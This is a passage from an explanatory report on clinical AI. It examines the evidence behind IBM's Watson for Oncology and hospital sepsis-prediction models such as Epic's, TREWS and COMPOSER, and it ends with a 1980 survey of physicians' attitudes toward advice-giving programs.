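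The documents are more damaging about what IBM knew. In mid-2017, Norden reported that customers found the system of little use and that IBM's own developers and oncologists had told him it was "very limited". A doctor at Jupiter told IBM executives that the hospital had bought it "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases. In June 2017, DiSanzo told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took it away.

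Norden also explained why IBM did not run a proper trial. Sophisticated customers would want forward-looking evidence that Watson improved adherence to guidelines, costs or quality of care, and he thought the existing product was unlikely to affect any of these. He warned that because IBM was already selling it, a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best" and seriously damage the business at worst. In interviews for the 2017 investigation, he had dismissed the need for a trial before sale by comparing Watson to a parachute, which nobody tests in a randomised trial. The comparison is poor because almost everyone who jumps without a parachute dies, which makes the benefit obvious. The difference between two chemotherapy regimens may be a few months of life in some patients, and doctors can detect that only by comparing large groups.

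### How often Watson agreed with doctors

Nearly all the published research measured concordance. In a typical study, doctors entered the cases of past or current patients into Watson and checked whether its list included the treatment chosen by the hospital's own specialists, usually a multidisciplinary team of oncologists, surgeons, radiologists and others. Some researchers counted only matches with Watson's green options, but most also accepted the orange ones. This decision made a large difference to the concordance rate, as these results collected by Wu and colleagues show.

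| Country and cancer | Patients | Matched a "recommended" option | Matched "recommended" or "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| China, breast | 1,301 | 25.1% | 69.4% |
| China, lung | 149 | 42.3% | 65.8% |
| South Korea, colon | 656 | 48.9% | 65.8% |
| South Korea, colon and rectum | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| South Korea, thyroid | 207 | 77% | 77% |

The Indian study came from Manipal Hospitals, where about 20 physicians took part in each case discussion. S. P. Somashekhar, who ran the study, valued Watson mainly for its speed. The team had time to discuss only one case in six.

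Zhou and colleagues pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. Their headline figure of 81.52% agreement covers only eight of the studies and 1,807 patients, and it counts both green and orange options. It also does not match their breakdown by stage, which adds up to 84.2%. When they counted only green options, they could use all nine studies, and agreement fell to 52.74%.

Wu and colleagues reviewed 26 studies and report agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. The low figure came from 95 Korean women with breast cancer and the high one from 24 Chinese women with ovarian cancer. The range is too narrow, because their table also includes a group of 42 Chinese patients with stomach cancer for whom agreement was 11.9%.

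Studies also differed in how they counted patients whose cases Watson did not support. The Chinese lung cancer study started with 182 patients and excluded 33 for this reason. Counting those 33 as failures would have lowered agreement from 65.8% to about 54%. De Dombal's team at Leeds had faced the same choice in 1972 and counted such patients as failures.

### Why agreement varied so much

Agreement varied by type of cancer, partly because treatment traditions differ between countries. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, agreement was highest for breast cancer, at 89%, and lowest for stomach cancer, at 58%. Surgeons in China and the United States operate on stomach cancer differently and follow different guidelines for treatment after surgery. Colon cancer treatment is more similar in the two countries, and agreement on it was higher.

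Agreement was usually lower in advanced disease, for which doctors have less evidence and more often have to adapt the treatment to the patient. In colorectal cancer, it was 91% for stages I to III and 75% for stage IV, in which the cancer has spread to distant organs. In lung cancer, agreement seemed higher in stage IV (91%) than in the earlier stages (63%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

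In the Indian study, Watson's recommendations were also far less likely to match the doctors' for women over 75 than for younger women. Kim and colleagues found that Watson did not recommend oxaliplatin, a common drug for bowel cancer, to patients over 70 because the drug can damage nerves. Such caution can be right for one 75-year-old and wrong for another, and a team that has met the patient can more easily judge which applies. Zhou and colleagues describe a man with lung cancer and active tuberculosis, for whom Watson recommended the standard chemotherapy and radiation. His doctors thought this might make the tuberculosis spread and kill him quickly, so they treated the infection first.

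Watson sometimes recommended drugs that were not available in the patient's country. Among 102 Chinese women with metastatic breast cancer, agreement was only 27.5%, and two-fifths of the disagreements arose because China had not yet approved a class of drugs called CDK4/6 inhibitors. Watson also lacked drugs that Chinese doctors commonly used. According to the lung cancer study, adding two local alternatives would have raised agreement from 65.8% to an estimated 93.2%.

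Costs had a similar effect. When South Korea's national insurance began to pay for biologic drugs in advanced colon cancer, doctors there switched to them, but Watson continued to recommend the older regimens. Agreement between Watson and the doctors on these patients fell from 64.2% to 20.3%, although neither the patients' disease nor Watson's advice had changed much. A hospital could not have predicted from the earlier figure that the system was about to become outdated.

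Local conditions explain only some of the disagreements between Watson and doctors. In a study of 1,977 Chinese women with breast cancer, the two agreed in 56% of cases. The doctors attributed only 11% of the disagreements to a drug being unavailable in China. They attributed 48% to a difference in clinical judgement and 33% to Watson's advice departing from the American guidelines on which IBM had partly based the system. Norden had made the same complaint while at IBM, writing that Memorial Sloan Kettering's recommendations sometimes reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence".

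### Why high agreement proved little

Some of the agreement between Watson and doctors comes from how researchers counted it. Suppose a patient has eight possible treatments, and Watson colours two green, three orange and three red. A doctor who picked one at random would match a green option 25% of the time, and a green or orange option 62.5% of the time. Counting orange therefore raises agreement by 37.5 percentage points, even if neither Watson nor the doctor has any medical knowledge. In Kim and colleagues' study, counting the orange options raised agreement by about 41 points.

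The 62.5% figure is not the right baseline for any particular study, because doctors don't choose at random and the number of options varied by patient. But a result of 87% means much less if chance alone would produce 62.5% than if it would produce 10%, and readers can't tell from the published percentages how much agreement chance would produce. Kim and colleagues did correct for chance in one comparison, of whether Watson and the doctors followed the American guidelines for the same patients. Their kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.255.

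Kim and colleagues' team followed the American guidelines in 97.1% of cases, and Watson's training drew on those guidelines too. The team and Watson would therefore agree in many cases, including any in which the guidelines were wrong.

Disagreement was no easier to interpret. In seven of the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, doctors chose a treatment that Watson had marked "not recommended" for 166 of 1,738 patients. If Watson was right, it could have spared up to 166 people a poor treatment, a strong reason to buy it. If the doctors were right, Watson gave bad advice in nearly one case in ten. A concordance study can't show who was right because, like the MYCIN evaluation, it uses doctors' judgement as the standard.

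A buyer would also want to know whether Watson improved on what doctors were already doing. At Jupiter, STAT's reporters watched it recommend the regimen that oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old patient with lung cancer. One oncologist said the supporting articles gave him more confidence, but the advice had told him nothing new. A Dutch company working with IBM told STAT it was not interested in concordance and wanted to know whether the system would "challenge us in our thinking".

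Norden, whose employer was using these studies to promote Watson for Oncology, wrote that their design "makes negative findings unlikely". Most of the early studies came from paying customers or had IBM staff among their authors.

### Studies of survival and of changed decisions

Wu and colleagues found three observational studies that compared survival between patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice and patients whose treatment did not. In 235 Chinese patients with stomach cancer, those with matching treatment survived for an average of 30.0 months and the others for 16.4 months. In 175 patients with colorectal cancer, those whose treatment did not match had about 2.8 times the risk of death after statistical adjustment. In the third study, 250 patients with colorectal cancer also had better survival when their treatment matched.

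Illness itself could have produced much of these large differences. A doctor may give a frail patient a gentler treatment than the one Watson recommends. The case then counts as a disagreement, and the patient is likely to die sooner whatever the treatment. In the study of 175 patients, those with advanced cancer were less likely to receive matching treatment and more likely to die early. Statistical adjustment can correct for cancer stage, but hospital records seldom include everything a doctor notices about how sick a patient is.

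If the recommended treatments did prolong life, that would be a reason to use them. But to justify buying Watson, a study would have to show that more patients received those treatments because the hospital had the system.

In an American study that came closer to answering that question, oncologists chose treatments for 88 breast cancer cases with and without Watson's advice. The study reported the share of their choices that agreed with Watson's.

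| Oncologists | Without Watson's advice | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer experts | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Specialists in other solid tumours | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| Blood cancer specialists | 60.7% | 88.5% |
| Breast cancer novices | 62.5% | 87.9% |

This is probably the best published evidence in Watson's favour. Experts ignored Watson or already agreed with it, while other doctors rose to the experts' level or slightly above it. The result fits IBM's stated aim of bringing specialist knowledge to hospitals that lack it. But the study measured agreement with Watson itself, so doctors who deferred to a wrong recommendation because of automation bias would count as having improved.

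Doctors reported other benefits, some of them harder to measure. In one Chinese study of 30 patients with colon cancer, Watson produced its report in an average of 7.3 minutes, compared with 15.5 minutes for a team consultation. At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat with five doctors while a large screen showed Watson's output. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, said that junior doctors found it easier to question their seniors when the survival figures were on display. He also thought patients understood their options better because they took home a printed packet. None of these benefits depended on Watson ranking treatments correctly, and a well-organised collection of guidelines and articles might have achieved the same.

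### The hospitals that turned it down, and the sale

Some hospitals decided against Watson without waiting for a trial. Oncologists at one Danish hospital compared Watson's advice with their own, found that the two agreed in only about 33% of cases, and dropped the project. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre at Copenhagen's Rigshospitalet that included oncology, told IBM that the system relied too heavily on American studies. Dutch hospitals did not adopt it either. In the United States, where its advice should have fitted best, only two hospitals had adopted it by the time of STAT's first investigation.

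The mismatch with local practice explains the Danish decision and much of the variation in Asia. IBM tried to fix it by letting hospitals add their own treatments. Doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok then complained that Watson was recommending the treatments they had just added. For a hospital with good specialists, the advice either didn't fit local practice or repeated what the specialists already knew. But local mismatch can't explain why a doctor in Florida found the product useless for most cases.

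Limited training data explains more of the bad advice. With one or two doctors for each cancer and a few hundred invented patients, the system could easily pick up the doctors' personal preferences and miss combinations such as lung cancer with severe bleeding. Norden recommended adding more cases, which would probably have helped. The technology also made improvement slow, and after nearly six years of work Watson covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, admitted that updating it was a struggle. He recalled that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed worldwide within a week of one conference presentation. MYCIN had gone out of date in the same way, though its builders had never sold it.

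An immature product with little training is normal at the start of a research project, but IBM overreached by selling Watson to hospitals at that stage, describing it as something more powerful, and leaving the important tests undone. Its executives could fairly say that the system was improving. By 2018 it covered 13 cancers, and the physician Joel Selanikio argued that year in *The Shaming of Watson* that it was already solving problems and getting better every year. But a newer version needed testing as much as an older one, and IBM had a commercial reason not to test either.

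In 2022 IBM sold Watson Health, the division that had offered Watson for Oncology and products for genomics, medical images and clinical trials. The division had also included Truven, a data company that IBM bought for $2.6 billion in 2016 to gain access to the records of 100 million patients.

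## Sepsis-prediction models in hospital records, 2015–2026

IBM had to persuade each hospital to buy Watson for Oncology, but Epic Systems, a Wisconsin software company, already supplied the electronic patient records of more than half of American hospitals. Within those records, it offered a model that warned of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. By 2021, 170 of its customers used the Epic Sepsis Model in hundreds of hospitals. In June of that year, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent test, in which the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

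### Sepsis and the appeal of early warning

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects 1.7 million American adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a notice from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). About one in three patients who die in hospital have it. Antibiotics and fluids work best when doctors give them early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

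Fever, a fast heartbeat and an abnormal white cell count can be signs of sepsis, but they also occur in many other illnesses, and no single test settles the diagnosis. Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan, said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors often can't be certain about sepsis while it is developing, though they can be afterwards.

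MYCIN's users had to type in the facts of each case. Electronic hospital records seemed to solve this problem. By the 2010s, many hospitals stored temperatures, blood results and drug orders electronically, so a program could check every patient several times an hour without any typing. Johns Hopkins University researchers published one such score, TREWScore, in 2015. Hospital managers also had a reason to want a warning system, because the federal government judges hospitals on sepsis care.

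### How Epic's model turned records into scores

Epic built its model from about 405,000 patient encounters (visits or hospital stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model used logistic regression, which assigned fixed weights to information such as age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. The software added up the weights that applied to a patient and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6.

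At Michigan the software recalculated the score about every 15 minutes, so a patient who stayed four days received almost 400 scores. A single score of 6 or more counted as an alert, so even a small chance of error in each score can add up to a large chance of a false alarm during a long stay.

The model spread largely because it was convenient. According to the Michigan researchers, as summarised in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, academics had developed many sepsis models that hospitals did not adopt. Record vendors instead supplied models that worked inside software the hospitals already had. Federal regulation was loose, and disclosure rules for such models came later.

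Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in its documents. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the Michigan researchers' complaint about an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), an early public test from Colorado, examined 8,206 stays at five hospitals. One of the nine authors worked for Epic. The model's AUC was 0.73, better than the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score, and 44% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. However, the Epic model's score typically reached the alert level seven hours after staff had first measured the patient's lactate, a substance in the blood that doctors check when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues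 acknowledged that the hospitals' existing sepsis programme might already have picked up some of these patients.

### The Michigan study of 2021

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*), Andrew Wong, Singh and their colleagues tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63.

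| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552), the specificity 83% (29,775 of 35,903) and the positive predictive value 12% (843 of 6,971). Doctors who assessed each flagged patient once would have seen about eight patients for each one with sepsis. Reassessing patients every time the score passed the cut-off would have taken 109 assessments to find each case of sepsis that began within the next four hours.

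The positive predictive value was lower at Michigan (12%) than at Colorado (44%) partly because sepsis was less common there, occurring in 7% of stays compared with 18%. Colorado's results imply a specificity of about 81%. With that specificity and Colorado's sensitivity of 66%, the positive predictive value at Michigan would have been about 20%. Michigan's lower sensitivity accounts for most of the remaining difference.

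An alert is most valuable when doctors have not yet acted. The Michigan researchers considered antibiotics timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Only 183 of the 843 true alerts were for patients who did not get timely antibiotics. Those 183 were 7% of all the patients with sepsis. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, incorrectly described the figure as 7% of the cases clinicians missed.

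The model missed a larger share of the patients who most needed a warning, those whom doctors treated late. Of the 1,709 patients it failed to flag, 60% received timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves roughly 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged 183 of about 870 patients treated late, or 21%, compared with about 39% of those treated on time.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said a higher one would have given ordinary doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it, and that customers could see its full formula. In a statement published by TechTarget, Epic claimed that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did, and that it would probably have found 183 patients at Michigan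 whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

The complaint about the cut-off is weak. Michigan's cut-off of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed more than the two-thirds of cases already missed. The AUC of 0.63 also summarizes performance across all possible cut-offs. Epic was right that 183 patients treated late is not a trivial number. But staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find each one, and a study of old records can't show whether the alert would have led to earlier treatment.

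Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. In a 2023 before-and-after study from Prisma, Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues warn that this result has a high potential for bias, because the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes and staff may have begun to notice milder cases.

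In a hypothetical hospital, staff recognise 100 cases of sepsis in a year, and 20 of the patients die. After an alert system arrives, staff look harder for sepsis and record 50 mild cases on top of the usual 100. One of these additional patients dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 14%, even though the alert has saved nobody.

### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

Singh did not think Epic's figures were wrong. The company had used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh said Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Hospitals also bill differently, so the codes do not reliably identify who had sepsis.

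The Michigan group instead used surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), together with a definition that combined diagnosis codes with recorded signs of inflammation and organ failure. This is closer to what federal agencies measure but is also imperfect. Dutta and colleagues tested a later version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in New England, and showed how much the choice of definition matters by applying three common ones to the same 198,494 encounters.

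| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |

Almost two and a half times as many cases meet one definition of sepsis as meet another, so AUCs from studies that use different definitions are hard to compare.

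The time of sepsis onset is just as uncertain. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read summaries based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Eight cases are a small sample, but the result suggests a model can correctly warn of sepsis several hours before the official onset and still be too late to help.

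### Predictions based on doctors' suspicions

A doctor might see a feverish patient at 9:00, suspect sepsis, and order a blood culture and antibiotics. At 9:15 the software recalculates the patient's sepsis score using the record, which now includes those orders. The score rises because patients who receive antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, and an alert appears. At 10:00 the patient's blood results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who compares the time of the alert with the formal onset will find that the model predicted sepsis 45 minutes early, even though the doctor had already acted 15 minutes before the alert.

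Researchers call it label leakage when the data used for a prediction contain information about the answer. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, which could reveal that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Even without that input, a model could pick up the doctor's suspicion from the tests ordered.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this affected Epic's model, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

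| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the strictest rule, the model's alerts were right about 5% of the time. Staff who picked patients at random would have been right as often, since about 5% of all the patients had sepsis.

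A doctor may order a lactate test without having recognised sepsis, so an alert after a routine test might still be useful. The researchers therefore also looked at scores from before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, regardless of which tests the doctor had already ordered. The AUC was still very low, at 0.55.

Besides leakage, the drop occurred because the record contains much less information early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders when clinicians first acted, compared with 79 when the patients met the formal criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, age and past visits, without using orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the fall in Epic's model might therefore have occurred without any leakage. The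 model's poor early performance is still a problem for clinical use, because early warnings have to rely on the data available at that point.

Other researchers found similar problems with timing. According to a 2023 study quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, the model seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis". Burgin and colleagues, cited by Kamran's group, found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model. Epic responded to the 2024 study in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* by pointing to organisations that had reported better patient outcomes with the same model under different workflows.

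### Nine hospitals and 800,000 encounters

Michigan might have been an unusually difficult place for the model. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023), researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University in St. Louis studied how much its performance varied between hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022.

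The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* gives the researchers' likely explanation, that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. Chemotherapy, for instance, can lower the white cell count in a patient with no infection. The researchers suggested that such models might be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. But those hospitals also have less sepsis, so a model could rank patients by risk more accurately there and still produce more false alarms for each true one.

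### Epic's second version

Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan results came out, and released it in 2022. The new model combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Its inputs still include medicines.

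*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained it. Andrew Wong and Singh were among the authors, so this was not a group of sympathetic researchers chosen by the company. To compare the health systems, the researchers set each one's cut-off at the score that flagged 60% of patients with sepsis.

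| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC before formal onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Cut-off that flagged 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
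| Median warning before clinicians acted, in correctly flagged cases | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The second version outperformed the first at every site; the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. More importantly, the second version's accuracy barely fell when the researchers excluded scores generated after clinicians had begun to act.

The cut-offs show why each hospital has to do its own testing. With MetroHealth's cut-off of 35, Michigan would have flagged far fewer than 60% of its patients with sepsis. A higher AUC also does not guarantee more reliable alerts. In the table, Oregon has a lower AUC than MetroHealth but a higher positive predictive value, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

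The 60% sensitivity was calculated without some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, and the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%.

The alerts were also live during the study, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Under Sepsis-3, patients are counted only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can make a patient more likely to be counted. The rate of sepsis at the four systems stayed close to its earlier level, which suggests that this effect was small.

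Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently and obtained a similar AUC of 0.89. But 68% of their encounters were emergency visits by patients who then went home, and such patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

They also repeated Kamran's test and concluded that the model's performance did not degrade significantly before treatment. This was true for blood cultures and antibiotics under Sepsis-3, but the AUC dropped to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test. The leakage seems much smaller than in the first version, though it may not have disappeared.

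False alarms remained common. At the cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model flagged 21% of all encounters at Mass General Brigham, and 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Even at very high scores, the positive predictive value never exceeded 50%.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that the usual method of evaluation makes Epic's sepsis model look better than it is. Most studies count one result per patient, based on the highest score, but clinicians have to respond to alerts as they come. Tuttle's group analysed 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston both by patient and by individual prediction, using the version of the model that Epic supplies before local retraining.

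| | One result per patient | Each prediction judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to interrupt staff less often. When the researchers simulated this with an eight-hour pause, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often silenced the alert that would have come shortly before sepsis began.

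Wong and colleagues also judged predictions separately and found much higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Their hospitals had retrained the model, which probably helped. Tuttle's group also calculated AUC differently, comparing patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaging the results. High scores and sepsis are both most common soon after arrival, which can partly explain a high AUC when an analysis pools all hours. Tuttle's lower figure may better reflect how well the model helps a nurse choose among patients admitted at about the same time.

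In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins researchers developed their early score into the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), with sustained input from nurses and intensive care doctors. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS replaced a rule-based alert in Epic's software at one 285-bed community hospital that appeared whenever a patient had two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ failure.

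The main study of patient outcomes, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, monitored more than 590,000 encounters at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises its results for 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. This is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies about 14 deaths per 100 patients instead of about 18.

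The study was large and prospective, and it measured deaths, which few sepsis studies do. But clinicians decided which alerts to confirm. They may have responded faster to patients with obvious signs of infection, or on shifts with enough staff. A patient with a confusing illness might be less likely to get a prompt response and more likely to die. As with the survival studies of Watson for Oncology, statistical adjustment can't fully correct for these differences.

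The study also included only patients for whom TREWS was running, and compared quick responses to its alerts with slow or absent ones. It did not compare hospitals that had TREWS with hospitals that did not, so it can't show what difference the system makes, which a hospital would want to know before buying it. If the alerts mostly confirmed what clinicians already suspected, quick responders might have treated their patients just as quickly without TREWS.

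Later publications have sometimes ignored these limits. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality. It contrasts TREWS with Epic's model. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary credits much of the difference between the systems to clinicians' involvement in the design. This is plausible, but the commentary itself notes that the systems also differed in their training data, definition of sepsis and support from hospitals.

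### COMPOSER in San Diego

Researchers at the University of California San Diego developed COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes an unusual safeguard in which the model labels a case "indeterminate" when the data look unlike those it learned from, for example because of a typing error or many missing values. This should reduce the false alarms caused by using a model on unfamiliar patients.

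In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared deaths before and after two emergency departments introduced COMPOSER, a model whose alerts went to nurses. Among 6,217 patients with sepsis between January 2021 and April 2023, in-hospital mortality was 17% lower, in relative terms, after the model was introduced.

This design comes closer than the TREWS study to what a hospital wants to know, because it compares care with and without the system. It also avoids the problem of clinicians choosing which alerts to confirm. However, anything else that changed over those 28 months could have contributed to the result. The study began during the Covid-19 pandemic, when emergency departments were under unusual pressure, and COMPOSER was introduced as part of a wider effort to improve care. The death rate could also have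 fallen because nurses with the alert recognised more mild cases, as in the hypothetical hospital.

The studies of TREWS and COMPOSER had different weaknesses but similar results, so it is reasonable to think that a well-designed alert can save lives. They don't establish how many, and both groups were studying systems developed at their own universities. The San Diego group has since added a large language model to help with uncertain cases (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*), so the 2024 outcome results apply to an earlier version of the system.

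### Randomised trials and FDA authorisation

Most of the randomised evidence is about how fast patients receive treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning models in emergency care and found that only three assessed more than accuracy. One, a single-centre trial in Thailand, randomly assigned clusters of patients to care with or without a machine-learning alert. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points.

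Yasir Tarabichi, a co-author of the four-system study of Epic's second version, led another randomised trial, published in 2022. It tested an alert for doctors and pharmacists in an emergency department, meant to get antibiotics to patients sooner. Faster antibiotics probably help people who have sepsis, but a complete assessment would also count the patients without sepsis who receive unnecessary antibiotics because of a false alarm.

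The FDA has authorised at least one machine-learning tool for sepsis. Bhargava and colleagues described its development and validation in *NEJM AI* in November 2024. Authorisation means a regulator has examined evidence about the product, which no regulator had done for Epic's model when hundreds of hospitals switched it on. But a validation study can't show whether using the tool reduces deaths.

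A trial large enough to detect an effect on deaths would be feasible. By a standard calculation, it would need about 3,900 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 17.6% to 14.3%, roughly the difference in the TREWS study. Randomising whole wards or hospitals would stop staff from applying what they learned from the alerts to patients in the comparison group, but it would require more patients, as would detecting a smaller benefit. The four health systems that tested Epic's second version recorded 7,401 encounters with sepsis, in periods ranging from two to about 17 months.

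## What the failures did to trust

According to a common account, failures such as MYCIN's and Watson's led medicine to distrust AI, and this distrust then held the field back. That is true only if the failures lowered trust and lower trust reduced use or investment. It also matters whose trust is in question. Clinicians decide whether to act on a tool's advice, hospitals whether to believe the company selling it, investors and research funders whether the field is worth their money, and patients whether they are comfortable with care that involves AI. There is a fair amount of evidence about clinicians and patients, but very little about hospitals and investors.

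### The 1980 Stanford survey

In the 1970s, MYCIN's builders were convinced, without proof, that doctors rejected statistical programs largely because those programs could not explain their advice. In 1980 they surveyed doctors, and *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports the answers of 146 physicians. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on AI in medicine, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty and local doctors who had not. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

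The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a program that gives medical advice. The scale ran from −2 to +2, and a positive rating meant that they considered the requirement important. These are some of the average ratings:

| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
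| Improve the cost efficiency of tests and treatments | 0.85 |
| Demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

The physicians ranked explanations first, as the builders had expected, and did not insist on perfect accuracy. On average they accepted 5.5 of eight proposed uses of computers in medicine, and they preferred programs that helped doctors to programs that took over their work. They did not expect computers to reduce the need for specialists or damage doctors' self-image. Their main worries were government control, higher costs and patients blaming the computer for bad treatment.

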